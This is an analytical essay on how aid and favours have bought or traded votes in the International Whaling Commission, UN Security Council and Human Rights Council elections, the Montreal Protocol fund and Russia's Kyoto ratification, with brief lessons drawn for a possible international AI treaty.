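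Aid from the anti-whaling donors had been falling for years before countries changed sides, probably in part for reasons unrelated to whaling. Grenada, for example, received unusually large amounts of American aid after the United States invaded it in 1983, and such sums tend to shrink. After accounting for the earlier decline, Dippel could not show that these donors had punished countries for joining Japan, although there was some sign that they had punished existing commission members that did so. He found no evidence that they rewarded countries for voting against whaling. Governments losing aid may have looked for a new donor, or Japan may have sought them out.

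The evidence is better than for most UN votes, but a few Caribbean islands account for much of the effect, and many countries joined Japan's side only in the last three years of the data. When Dippel measured aid in percentage terms and looked only at members that attended, the increase in Japanese aid was no longer statistically significant. Working with Japan in the commission may also have led to other dealings, such as fisheries projects, that brought in aid without any bargain over votes.

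### Why a majority in 2006 did not end the moratorium

In June 2006, at the commission's meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, Japan's side won a majority for the first time in over two decades. Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* gives the vote as 33 to 32. The resolution, the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, called the moratorium no longer necessary and called for the commission to return to managing whaling. Since the margin was one vote and most of the majority received foreign aid, Japanese money may well have decided the result. Such cases are rare in the evidence on aid for votes. The declaration was only a statement, however, and at the same meeting the commission rejected Japan's proposals to let coastal communities catch 150 minke whales a year and to abolish the sanctuary around Antarctica.

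Japan needed a three-quarters majority to change the Schedule, or 49 votes with 65 members voting, and it had 33. In Dippel's model of vote buying, a briber can persuade an opponent to change sides, persuade one to stay away, or bring in a new member. Japan could have reached three-quarters if 16 of its 32 opponents had changed sides, 21 had stayed away, or 63 new supporters had joined.

Recruiting new members is the least efficient of these methods, although Japan's side grew mostly this way. Under a simple majority, persuading one opponent to switch has the same effect as recruiting two supporters, and under a three-quarters rule it has the same effect as recruiting four. The other side could also recruit, and under the three-quarters rule each new anti-whaling member cancelled out three new supporters of Japan. If seven more rich countries opposed to whaling had joined, Japan would have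 needed 21 more small states to offset them.

Japan kept trying to get practical results from the vote. In February 2007 it invited every member to a conference in Tokyo on "normalising" the commission, but only 35 countries came. Talks on a compromise failed in 2010, and Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt.

Japan could also lose votes it had bought. Panama voted with Japan on nearly everything from 2001 to 2003 but never in 2005 and 2006. Belize switched too. Japan proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. This is odd for a country accused of buying votes, because secrecy would have stopped it from checking how members voted. Dippel suggests that secrecy might have made votes cheaper to buy by protecting governments from their own voters, few of whom supported whaling.

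### Japan's departure in 2019

Japan had fewer options than Norway and Iceland. Norway had kept its objection to the moratorium, and Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with an objection. Japan had withdrawn its objection and relied on research permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research under the convention.

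In September 2018 Japan asked the commission to set up a committee on sustainable whaling and to begin changing the convention so that a simple majority could amend the Schedule. Members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left at the end of June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Japan's whaling industry is too small to explain why the country paid for votes for so long. Miller and Dolsak describe whaling as marginal to the Japanese economy but culturally important. In *What Drives Japanese Whaling Policy?*, Butler-Stroud (2016), of the campaign group Whale and Dolphin Conservation, instead points to domestic politics and to Japan's wish to influence more valuable fisheries agreements. Japan gained the legal freedom to whale by leaving the commission, after its allies' votes had failed to secure it.

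### The recruited members after Japan left

Japan no longer has a vote, but some of its allies still argue for its position. In 2022, 2024 and 2026, Antigua and Barbuda, which has never hunted whales commercially, proposed reviving commercial whaling, but none of its proposals came to a vote.

In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda's whaling commissioner, Daven Joseph, was asked about a possible exchange of favours with Japan. He pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese assistance over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?", according to *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* by OceanCare, a group that campaigns against whaling. That is about $10 million a year for a country of fewer than 100,000 people. In a 2026 poll for a local ocean trust, 64 per cent of residents opposed commercial whaling and 68 per cent did not know that their government supported it.

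A campaigner quoted in *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* (Hürriyet Daily News) said such proposals showed that Japan still influenced the commission from outside. She may be right, but Dippel's data end in 2006 and Japan is still a donor, so nobody has tested whether governments would still vote this way if the payments stopped. Some governments may also now believe the argument about using marine resources, or may resent pressure from rich countries.

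Japan's side has become smaller, at least in the recorded votes.

| Year | Question | Votes for the pro-whaling position | Votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | St Kitts and Nevis Declaration | 33 | 32 |
| 2018 | Japan's reform package | 27 | 41 |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the moratorium | 12 | 37 |
| 2024 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 14 | 40 |

These votes were on different questions, and attendance explains part of the fall. Only 57 of the 88 members could vote at the 2024 meeting in Peru. Visa problems kept some delegates from developing countries away, including the commission's Guinean chair. Benin's delegate complained of intimidation after the votes.

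A small group can still block changes to the Schedule. Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay have sought a South Atlantic sanctuary since the late 1990s. In 2024 their proposal won 40 of the 54 votes cast, one short of the 41 it needed (IISD, 2024). At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, it fell four votes short, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). Two usual supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, did not attend.

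Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored Antigua and Barbuda's 2026 resolution. Its supporters withdrew it on the last day of the Hobart meeting (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the commission's budget, according to OceanCare's *IWC70*. The moratorium remains in force after 40 years, but Japan, Norway and Iceland, the three countries that want to whale commercially, all do so outside it.

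### What the voting threshold does

Because changing the commission's rules takes a three-quarters majority, a patron needs to buy far fewer votes to block a change than to pass one. With 65 members voting, it needs 49 votes to pass a change but only 17 to block it. Japan's recruits could not lift the moratorium, but votes like theirs have kept the South Atlantic sanctuary from passing even without Japan present. The threshold also does not constrain a country that leaves the commission.

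An AI treaty with open membership and one vote per member would give rich states similar reasons to recruit members who would vote with them. If the treaty began with strict limits on training powerful systems, requiring a three-quarters majority to change them would protect them from a bought simple majority. If it began with weak limits, as a compromise treaty probably would, the same rule would let a state that opposed stricter limits block them by securing just over a quarter of the votes.

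## Vote trading in UN elections

In vote trading, one state promises to back another's candidacy or resolution in return for the same. In UN elections, governments mostly exchange votes for other votes rather than for money. The trade is often a tactical link, since a government may promise its vote for a Security Council seat in exchange for support in an unrelated election years later. Because UN elections use a secret ballot, neither government can check whether the other kept its word, whereas Japan could look up how each member of the whaling commission had voted.

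### How a state wins a seat

Each year the General Assembly fills five of the Security Council's ten elected seats and about a third of the Human Rights Council's 47 seats. Five regional groups share the seats on each council.

| Regional group | Elected Security Council seats | Human Rights Council seats |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 13 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | 13 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 8 |
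| Western Europe and others | 2 | 7 |

A government that wants a seat first declares its candidacy to its group. If the group puts forward only as many candidates as it has seats, diplomats call the list a clean slate. The African Group has written rules and rotates its Security Council seats among parts of the continent, while the other groups rely mostly on informal understandings.

The General Assembly votes even when there are only as many candidates as seats, known as a "clean slate". A Security Council candidate needs two-thirds of the states voting, or 129 votes if all 193 members take part, according to *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation. Abstentions and blank ballots do not count. A Human Rights Council candidate needs more than half of all UN members, or 97 votes, according to Shang Xuqian's Xinhua article *15国当选联合国人权理事会成员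 其中6国连任* (2026).

If no candidate wins two-thirds of the vote for a Security Council seat, the Assembly votes again on only the leading candidates, two for each open seat. After three such rounds, it allows new candidates for up to three rounds, and it alternates between the two kinds of round until someone wins. In June 2026, Kyrgyzstan and the Philippines competed for one seat. Kyrgyzstan received 105 votes in the first round, according to PassBlue's *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council's 2027-28 Term* (2026), and won after three more rounds.

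Many UN elections are uncontested. In 2025, every regional group put forward only as many candidates for the Security Council as it had seats to fill, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2025* (2025). In October 2026, all 15 candidates for the Human Rights Council ran unopposed and won, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

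### How governments trade pledges

Adam Chapnick, who teaches defence studies at the Canadian Forces College, wrote in Policy Options that since the 1970s governments have often announced Security Council candidacies up to a decade early to deter rivals. Ireland announced in 2005 that it would run in the 2020 election, and Norway followed in 2007. Both immediately began arranging vote swaps with as many governments as they could.

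In 2015 WikiLeaks released 61,000 Saudi foreign ministry files, some of which concerned the November 2013 Human Rights Council election. *UK helped Saudi Arabia get UN human rights role through 'secret deal'* (Osborne, 2015) reports that the British mission in New York sent the Saudi mission a memorandum asking for its support. The Saudi diplomats forwarded it to Riyadh and suggested that the ministry might "exchange support with the United Kingdom", with each country backing the other's candidacy.

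Another cable proposed the same arrangement to Russia, making Saudi support conditional on Russian support. Neuer's *Leaked cables* names Mexico and Nigeria as further partners and quotes Saudi approval of $100,000 for the campaign. Neuer runs UN Watch, a group that campaigns against the Human Rights Council's treatment of Israel, and describes the deals as done. The passages he and Osborne quote are requests and offers, which do not prove that Britain or Russia accepted.

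Britain, Russia and Saudi Arabia all won seats. Britain asked for the Saudi vote before the election, when a rival might still have entered. Early pledges can deter a rival, so they may affect an election long before anyone votes. Amnesty International UK's *The UK is trading away its credibility* found the request strange, because Britain's election was uncontested and it did not need the Saudi vote.

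A campaign team then adds up the promises and compares the total with the number of votes it needs. The total is unreliable, partly because some governments promise support to every candidate. Western Europe's two Security Council seats come up together, so each state casts two votes. If all 193 states vote, they cast 386 votes, but three candidates would need 387 to win two-thirds (129 votes) each. If all three believe they have enough pledges, at least one state has promised more votes than it has.

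### Who wins Security Council seats

In *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council*, Dreher, Gould and colleagues (2014) studied 180 elections from 1970 to 2005, counting each region's choice in each year as one election. They called an election contested if an extra candidate received at least ten votes. Only 36 elections (20 per cent) were contested. In the rest, the General Assembly approved what the regional group had already decided.

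The model treats each election result as a mixture of the regional group's preferences and the Assembly's. The Assembly's weight is zero on a clean slate, when there are only as many candidates as seats, and rises with each extra candidate. With three candidates for two seats and 25 eligible countries, there is one extra candidate out of a possible 23, so the weight is 1/23, or about 4 per cent.

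The only pattern that held in every region and period was that countries took turns. Dreher and colleagues divided the number of years a country had waited by the number of eligible rivals. A 1 per cent longer wait by this measure raised the chance of election by 6.1 per cent in the Western European group, 5.7 per cent in Asia and 1.8 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. Populous countries also did better in every region except Eastern Europe. But when the Assembly had a real choice, neither a country's turn nor its population made a detectable difference.

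Dreher and colleagues found that American development aid did not help countries win seats. Countries that received American military aid were more likely to win contested votes, but this result is based on only 36 elections. Uzonyi found that states that give more aid are more likely to win, which does not contradict these results because Dreher and colleagues tested the effect of receiving aid.

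The study had no data on pledges, so it cannot show how many votes governments traded. Taking turns is itself a trade, though, because a government stands aside now and expects its neighbours to do the same later. Governments can see whether their neighbours have entered the race, which may be why turn-taking appears in the regional groups but not in the Assembly's secret ballot.

### Pledges and votes in 2020 and 2026

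The Western European group had three candidates for its two seats in both 2020 (Chapnick) and 2026 (Gareis 2026, *Trotz Rückschlag den multilateralen Kurs halten*).

| Election | Candidate | Announced | Votes in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Norway | 2007 | 130 |
| 2020 | Ireland | 2005 | 128 |
| 2020 | Canada | 2016 | 108 |
| 2026 | Portugal | 2013 | 134 |
| 2026 | Austria | 2011 | 131 |
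| 2026 | Germany | 2024 | 104 |

In both years the candidate that announced last lost by at least 20 votes. Chapnick thinks Canada lost mainly because other governments had already promised their votes. New Zealand had traditionally voted for Canada and left its second vote unused, which made it harder for Canada's rivals to reach two-thirds. This time it had promised one of its votes to Ireland, which got exactly the 128 votes it needed. If New Zealand kept that promise, it spared Ireland a second round, but the ballot is secret, so nobody outside its government can be sure that it did.

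Germany is a better test of whether governments keep their pledges. According to DW's *Germany's UN defeat* (2026), sources in government circles claimed the day after the vote that enough countries had promised support to give Germany the necessary two-thirds, but they gave no exact count. Afghanistan and Venezuela had lost their votes over unpaid dues shortly before the election, so if the other 191 members all voted, the threshold was 128. Germany received 104 votes, so by that claim at least 24 countries broke their promises. The number is higher if some of the 104 votes came from countries that had promised nothing.

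The claim is convenient for a government that has just lost, since it puts the blame on others. But it fits Chapnick's observation that many states promise a vote in return for a concession, such as more aid, and then vote for someone else. States may also break promises unintentionally. Dutch officials once estimated that up to a quarter of UN ambassadors vote without instructions from their capitals, so a foreign ministry's promise may never reach the ambassador who votes.

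Gareis doubts that Germany's lateness mattered most. Germany had served on the Security Council every eight years since 1987 and had been seeking support informally long before 2024, and in 2010 it beat Canada and Portugal in the first round. He gives more weight to anger over German positions on the war in Gaza and on American military action in Venezuela and Iran, and to cuts that could leave German aid in 2027 at roughly half its 2023 peak. A few African diplomats told PassBlue that Germany's votes on Palestine may have hurt it. Russia campaigned against Germany because of its support for Ukraine. Austria sent senior envoys to countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America and made deals over elections to other UN bodies.

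Because the ballot is secret, it is impossible to say how many votes Germany lost over each of these. Most of them, however, arose or grew worse while Germany was collecting support. Events before June 2026 could undo earlier promises, and it seems that many promises were not kept.

### Why governments keep promises that nobody can check

Governments usually give up little by voting as promised. Most probably have no strong preference between Portugal and Austria, so a small favour, or the habit of keeping their word, is enough to decide their vote. Keeping the promise becomes harder when a government starts to care who wins, as some evidently did over Gaza.

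Repeated dealings should also discourage cheating, because the Assembly holds elections every year and a government known for breaking promises would soon have nobody to trade with. But this depends on finding out who cheated, and a losing candidate learns only its vote total. Suppose Germany had 128 pledges and all its 104 votes came from countries that had pledged. Then 24 of the 128, or about one in five, broke their word. If Germany cut aid to any one of the 128 on suspicion, it would be punishing an honest government about four times out of five.

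Reputation therefore protects these trades only weakly. Clean slates protect them better, because they leave voters with no other candidate to prefer. A government that promised to support an unopposed candidate can still leave its ballot blank, but gains little from it. Security Council Report writes that no unopposed candidate has ever lost a seat to a late challenger, but Dreher and colleagues describe an apparent exception. In 1993 the African Group nominated Rwanda and Guinea-Bissau for two seats, but Guinea-Bissau received only 82 votes in the first round, and Nigeria then entered and won.

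Votes on Security Council resolutions are public, so the United States can reward members according to how they voted. It could not do this in a UN election, where ballots are secret. A donor that pays for votes there has to pay either every country that claims to have supported it or none of them.

Treaty duties are harder to secure than vote pledges, because a state must keep them for years and may gain much more by cheating. If a state trained AI in secret, other members could not tell whether it was keeping its commitments, just as a candidate in a secret ballot cannot tell who kept their pledges. Regional groups avoid this problem by bargaining over who stands for election, which is public. An AI treaty could similarly make benefits depend on acts that others can observe, such as admitting inspectors.

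### Attempts to change the practice

The 2006 resolution that founded the Human Rights Council asked states to consider each candidate's human rights record, which leaves no obvious place for vote swaps. It did not ban them, and a secret ballot would make a ban impossible to enforce. Campaigners have therefore concentrated on individual candidates. Human Rights Watch's *UN Violators Undermine Human Rights Council* (2016) called Russia unfit to serve because of its conduct in Syria, and also criticised Saudi Arabia over its bombing of Yemen. Three days later Russia narrowly lost its seat to Croatia, while Saudi Arabia, whose regional group had only as many candidates as seats, kept its own. Saudi Arabia failed to win a seat in 2020 and 2024, according to Reprieve's *Saudi Arabia fails bid to win seat at UN Human Rights Council* (2024). In both years its group had more candidates than seats.

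Those results suggest that competition matters more than campaigning. Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026) reported that rights groups criticised the uncontested 2026 election for giving seats to countries with poor records. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* makes a similar complaint about Security Council elections, where rivals often stand aside before the Assembly votes.

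Chapnick argues for fewer contested elections because a contested race lets countries outside the group play Western states off against one another in return for promises nobody can verify. He proposes a planned slate for the Western European group, with large contributors such as Germany serving regularly and San Marino less often. The group nearly adopted such a plan around 2010. A planned slate would end most vote trading in the Assembly by settling the result earlier, which is what the rights groups object to.

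Security Council races may be becoming more contested. India ran unopposed for the 2021–22 term, but faces Tajikistan in the June 2027 election for a 2028–29 seat. *India's 2028–29 UN Security Council Campaign* (2026), published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, warns that good bilateral relations no longer guarantee votes.

Diplomats rarely defend vote trading in public. The British Foreign Office would not confirm the Saudi deal, telling IBTimes UK that it was "standard practice" not to reveal how it voted. According to a report reprinted by UN Watch (2015), when Channel 4 pressed Prime Minister David Cameron on the deal, he defended the wider relationship with Saudi Arabia, saying that Saudi intelligence had once stopped a bomb that might have exploded over Britain. If that was the real reason for the deal, the vote was a small part of a larger exchange, and Britain had a motive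 to keep its promise even though Saudi Arabia could not check how it voted.

Vote trading under a secret ballot has a better defence than the one Cameron gave. A small state with no aid to offer has one vote, the same as a rich state, and trading it may be its only way to win a seat. The secret ballot also lets it resist a powerful government without being punished. Open ballots would let voters at home see how their diplomats had voted, but they would also let a donor check every vote it had paid for.

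## The ozone fund and Russia's price for the Kyoto Protocol

A government gives up little by voting in a UN body, but an environmental treaty can require it to change how its factories operate for decades. Since 1991, rich countries have paid developing countries, in three-year rounds, to phase out the ozone-destroying chemicals restricted by the 1987 Montreal Protocol. For the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the European Union did Russia a single favour by backing its entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2004. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

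### Why India and China held out

The Montreal Protocol at first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten extra years before the cuts applied to them, but India and China still refused to join. Both expected to need far more refrigerators, the substitutes cost more, and a few Western companies owned the technology.

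When the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990, the treaty had 60 parties, which made and used over 90 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). India and China mattered because of what they would produce later. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the meeting that two countries outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people, and that such countries needed incentives to skip the CFC stage of industrial growth.

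Rich countries made part of their contributions depend on who joined. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million to a new fund, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund's basic budget for its first three years was $160 million, which could rise to $240 million as more countries joined. The United States was to pay a quarter, the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported.

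Technology was harder to settle than money, because companies owned the patents and governments could not easily order them to share. One developing country's delegate complained that rich countries passed laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe alternatives. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that under the compromise the treaty's members would take "every practicable step" to make safe technology available.

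At the end of the London meeting, India's and China's delegates said they would recommend joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined between the London meeting and the next annual meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010), a study of why India and China ratified, credits the treaty's success to the fund and the guidelines on technology transfer.

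### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. *Article 10* of the treaty requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, with money that is additional to other aid.

An incremental cost is the extra cost of doing without the chemical. Suppose a factory that makes refrigerators with CFCs could stop using them by spending $2 million on new equipment and $100,000 a year more on coolant (these figures are invented). The fund would pay the $2 million and, for a limited transition period, the extra cost of the coolant. It may subtract any savings from the new equipment. The official list of costs, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, also covers patents, royalties, retraining and plants that close early.

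A government makes little profit from the ozone fund, but it also loses little by joining. The fund pays for named projects, and four agencies, including the World Bank, deliver most of them. By contrast, the extra aid that elected members of the Security Council receive may help leaders more than their countries.

An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the fund's spending. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so that neither donors nor recipients dominate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equality of votes "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. At the London meeting, however, the delegate of one major contributor said that the arrangement should not bind negotiators on other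 issues, and Article 10 contains a clause to that effect. Anyone proposing a similar fund for AI will have to take that clause into account.

### The trade limits

Alongside the fund, the treaty penalised countries that stayed out. Under *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, members had to stop importing the original controlled chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of them from non-members. Members could not subsidise exports to non-members of equipment for making the chemicals.

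A non-member could escape the trade bans if the parties found that it was fully complying with the cuts. The penalty was therefore aimed more at pollution than at refusal to sign. This makes it a substantive link, since unrestricted trade would have let CFC producers move to countries outside the treaty. The trade limits were also meant to draw countries in, and Brack, writing on the treaty's trade measures, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

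Scott Barrett, who had been pessimistic about self-enforcing treaties in his 1994 models, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the ozone treaty's trade limits changed governments' incentives. Without such limits, each government does better by staying out and letting others act. The limits make a government's best choice depend on how many others have joined, because each new member increases the trade that outsiders lose.

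In the ten-state example used earlier, any state after the third lost 1.5 by joining. Suppose members stop trading in certain goods with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.3 for every member that cuts it off. With three members, an outsider loses 0.9, which is less than 1.5, so it stays out. With six members, it loses 1.8, so it joins, which gives the remaining states an even stronger reason to join. Once all ten are in, a state that left would save 1.5 and lose 2.7.

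Such a treaty can settle at three members or at ten, but not in between, so it needs enough members at the start to pass the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could therefore take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Some countries may still find joining too expensive. If restraint cost one poor state a net 4 instead of 1.5, it would rather stay out and lose 2.7 in trade. A payment of 1.5 cuts its loss from joining to 2.5, so it joins. Without trade limits, this would tempt the original members to leave, but with them any member that leaves loses its trade. Payments and penalties together can therefore sustain a large treaty when payments alone would not. Barrett also thought that the payments made the penalties fairer, since poor countries had done little to cause the damage.

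### Other explanations of the treaty's success

The United States had strong reasons of its own to support the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the treaty would bring the United States more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, for about $21 billion in costs. The country would have gained over $1 trillion even by acting alone. American chemical companies, including DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their foreign competitors. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes for CFCs.

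Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped everywhere, and at the London meeting many rich countries reported that they were well ahead of schedule. Substitutes also kept the fund small. By 2025, countries had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, or about $110 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. If ending CFC use had been as expensive as ending coal use, donors would probably have refused to cover the full extra cost.

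These two explanations account for the rich countries' behaviour, but not for that of India and China, which faced the same science and the same substitutes before 1990 and stayed out. The import ban had not persuaded them either, since it was already in force when they arrived in London. They changed their position when the fund was agreed, which is good evidence that the fund mattered. But the export ban was due in 1993, and both countries would have found it harder to refuse as that date approached, so it is impossible to separate the two effects from the dates alone.

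The treaty's Kigali Amendment of 2016 gives a slightly better test. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier ozone-destroying chemicals and warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. Its trade limits do not begin until 2033, but the fund is already paying for the cuts. By July 2026, 173 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, including India and China, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Of the 25 that had not, 19 were developing countries. Money and substitutes have thus brought in most countries without a trade penalty in force, though the coming penalty may have influenced some of them.

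Most likely, the fund was decisive for India and China, and the trade limits mattered more to small countries that imported all their CFCs and could not threaten anyone by staying out.

### Thirty-five years of payments

Late in 1992, four of the donors (France, the United Kingdom, Italy and the Netherlands) were behind on their contributions for 1991 and 1992, according to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. The trade limits could keep a donor in the treaty but could not force it to pay its contributions.

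The members set a new budget every three years, which gives recipients a reason to stay and donors a chance to ask what their money achieved. In 2002, they linked $573 million to halving developing countries' CFC production and use by 2005, as UNEP FI's *$573 million in funding agreed for cutting developing country CFCs by 50%* (2002) reported. From 1994 to 2023, every three-year budget was between $450 million and $573 million, according to the Multilateral Fund, so inflation steadily reduced its value. The budget for 2024 to 2026 rose to $965 million.

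The results are among the best of any treaty. The original protocol has 198 parties, and the world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The environmental campaign group EIA (2025) found that developing countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, early substitutes for CFCs that do less harm to the ozone layer. Almost all parties met their first HFC targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

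The ozone treaty has had failures. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. In 1999 China had accepted $150 million from the fund to close its CFC production. The fund had paid to close known factories, but illegal ones could still open because CFCs remained cheap to make. Emissions fell again after Chinese inspectors acted. Emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are also higher than governments' reports suggest. In November 2026 the parties responded with a decision that only encourages countries to share measurements.

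The treaty's parties can also punish members. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other members, the first time they had used this sanction.

The fund pays factories to convert, so each payment eventually ends. Once a factory has switched to a substitute, it can claim nothing more for its CFC line. Switching back would be difficult and expensive because most CFC suppliers have disappeared. Developing countries have kept to the CFC ban long after most of the money for CFC conversion was spent. This is probably the best evidence that a commitment can outlast a side payment, although the same countries still receive money to phase out other chemicals and would risk losing it by returning to CFCs.

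The treaty has also survived bad relations between the United States, its largest donor, and China, its largest recipient. The United States has proposed reclassifying China as a developed country, which would end China's access to the fund. Both countries remain parties, and in 2025 both sat on the Executive Committee.

The latest funding round was the most contentious in years. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The United States and Australia argued that the last budget had far exceeded needs, and several donors wanted estimates based on what countries actually use instead of the most they are allowed to use. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier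 budgets.

EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the sum did not match what countries need. The donors' position had some merit, since almost half of the package is unspent money. But EIA had already called the underspending a missed opportunity. If spending picks up, the fund will run short just before the 2030 deadline for ending most HCFC use, and some governments may then slow their cuts and blame the donors.

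### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's future

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. To take effect under Article 25, it needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol reached 55 ratifications in May 2002, but the emissions threshold was harder to meet because President George W. Bush had announced in March 2001 that the United States would not ratify.

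| Country or group | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Poland | 3.0% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| All others | 5.4% |

Without the United States, the other industrialised countries had 63.9 per cent. Without Russia as well, they had 46.5 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect even if all of them ratified. By 2004 the countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 per cent, and Russia's share would bring the total to almost 62.

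Russia had begun to collect concessions before then. Its target was only to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third, so it expected to have billions of tonnes of spare emission permits to sell. At talks in Marrakesh in November 2001, the other countries almost doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon stored in managed forests, from about 18 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In September 2002 Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, said ratification would come in the very near future, but it did not. President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the treaty, claiming it would hold back Russian growth.

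### Did the WTO deal buy Russia's ratification?

A country that wants to join the WTO must first settle terms with each existing member that asks for talks. The EU, Russia's largest trading partner, objected mainly that cheap domestic gas subsidised Russian industry. On 21 May 2004, at a summit in Moscow, the two sides signed an agreement in which the EU settled for a Russian promise to roughly double domestic gas prices for industry by 2010. Putin said the same day that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO, that this was bound to have a positive effect on Russia's position on Kyoto, and that Russia would move faster towards ratifying the protocol.

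Russia's government approved ratification at the end of September 2004, the lower house voted for it by 334 to 73 in October, and Putin signed the law in early November. Russia deposited its ratification with the United Nations on 18 November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

Putin's statement and the order of events make a link hard to deny. Russia had delayed ratification for more than two years, and the EU wanted Kyoto in force more than any other major economy did. Ratification was still uncertain after May, because Illarionov kept campaigning against it and the Russian Academy of Sciences had advised Putin that the treaty lacked a scientific basis.

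But ratification may have been worthwhile for Russia even without the EU's favour. Russia could meet its target without doing anything, and could earn money from its spare permits only if the treaty took effect. It therefore had good reason to ratify eventually, and to see what it could get first. Ratifying also improved its standing in Europe and required little in return. The EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO, and might have accepted the same gas terms without Kyoto. No published text made either agreement conditional on the other.

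The WTO deal probably determined when Russia ratified and helped Putin overrule his advisers, but he was willing to ratify at all because Russia's target was weak. If Russia had faced deep cuts, EU support for its WTO application would hardly have been enough. That support may still have had a larger effect than any payment for a UN vote, because the treaty would not have entered into force without Russia.

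### After the payment

The EU had delivered its side of the bargain in May 2004 and had little left to withhold. Russia still had to settle with other WTO members, including the United States in 2006 and Georgia in 2011, and it joined in August 2012. Four months later, at Doha, governments agreed on a second set of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020. Russia had announced by the end of 2010 that it would not take a second target, saying that the United States and China had no binding ones. Its delegation still objected at Doha when the chair pushed through limits on the use of spare permits from the first period.

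Russia kept its promise. It met its first target, which was never in doubt, and remained a party to the protocol. The EU's deal had secured only ratification, which imposed no duty after 2012. That one-time deal does not explain everything that followed, because Japan and New Zealand also refused second targets without any such deal, and Canada withdrew. The countries that did accept second targets produced only about 15 per cent of world emissions. Kyoto also had no limits on trade with countries outside it, its targets expired, and cutting carbon dioxide costs far more than replacing CFCs. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits through an adjustment that binds all of them automatically, whereas each Kyoto period needed a new agreement that any government could decline.

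Comparing Russia's record under the ozone treaty with its record under Kyoto holds the country constant. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries to stop making CFCs, after the Soviet collapse had left its factories without money to convert. The other parties restricted its CFC exports. A group of donor governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, paid for the phase-out in stages. Russia closed its last CFC plants at the end of 2000. The donors could inspect the closures and withhold the next instalment if a plant kept running.

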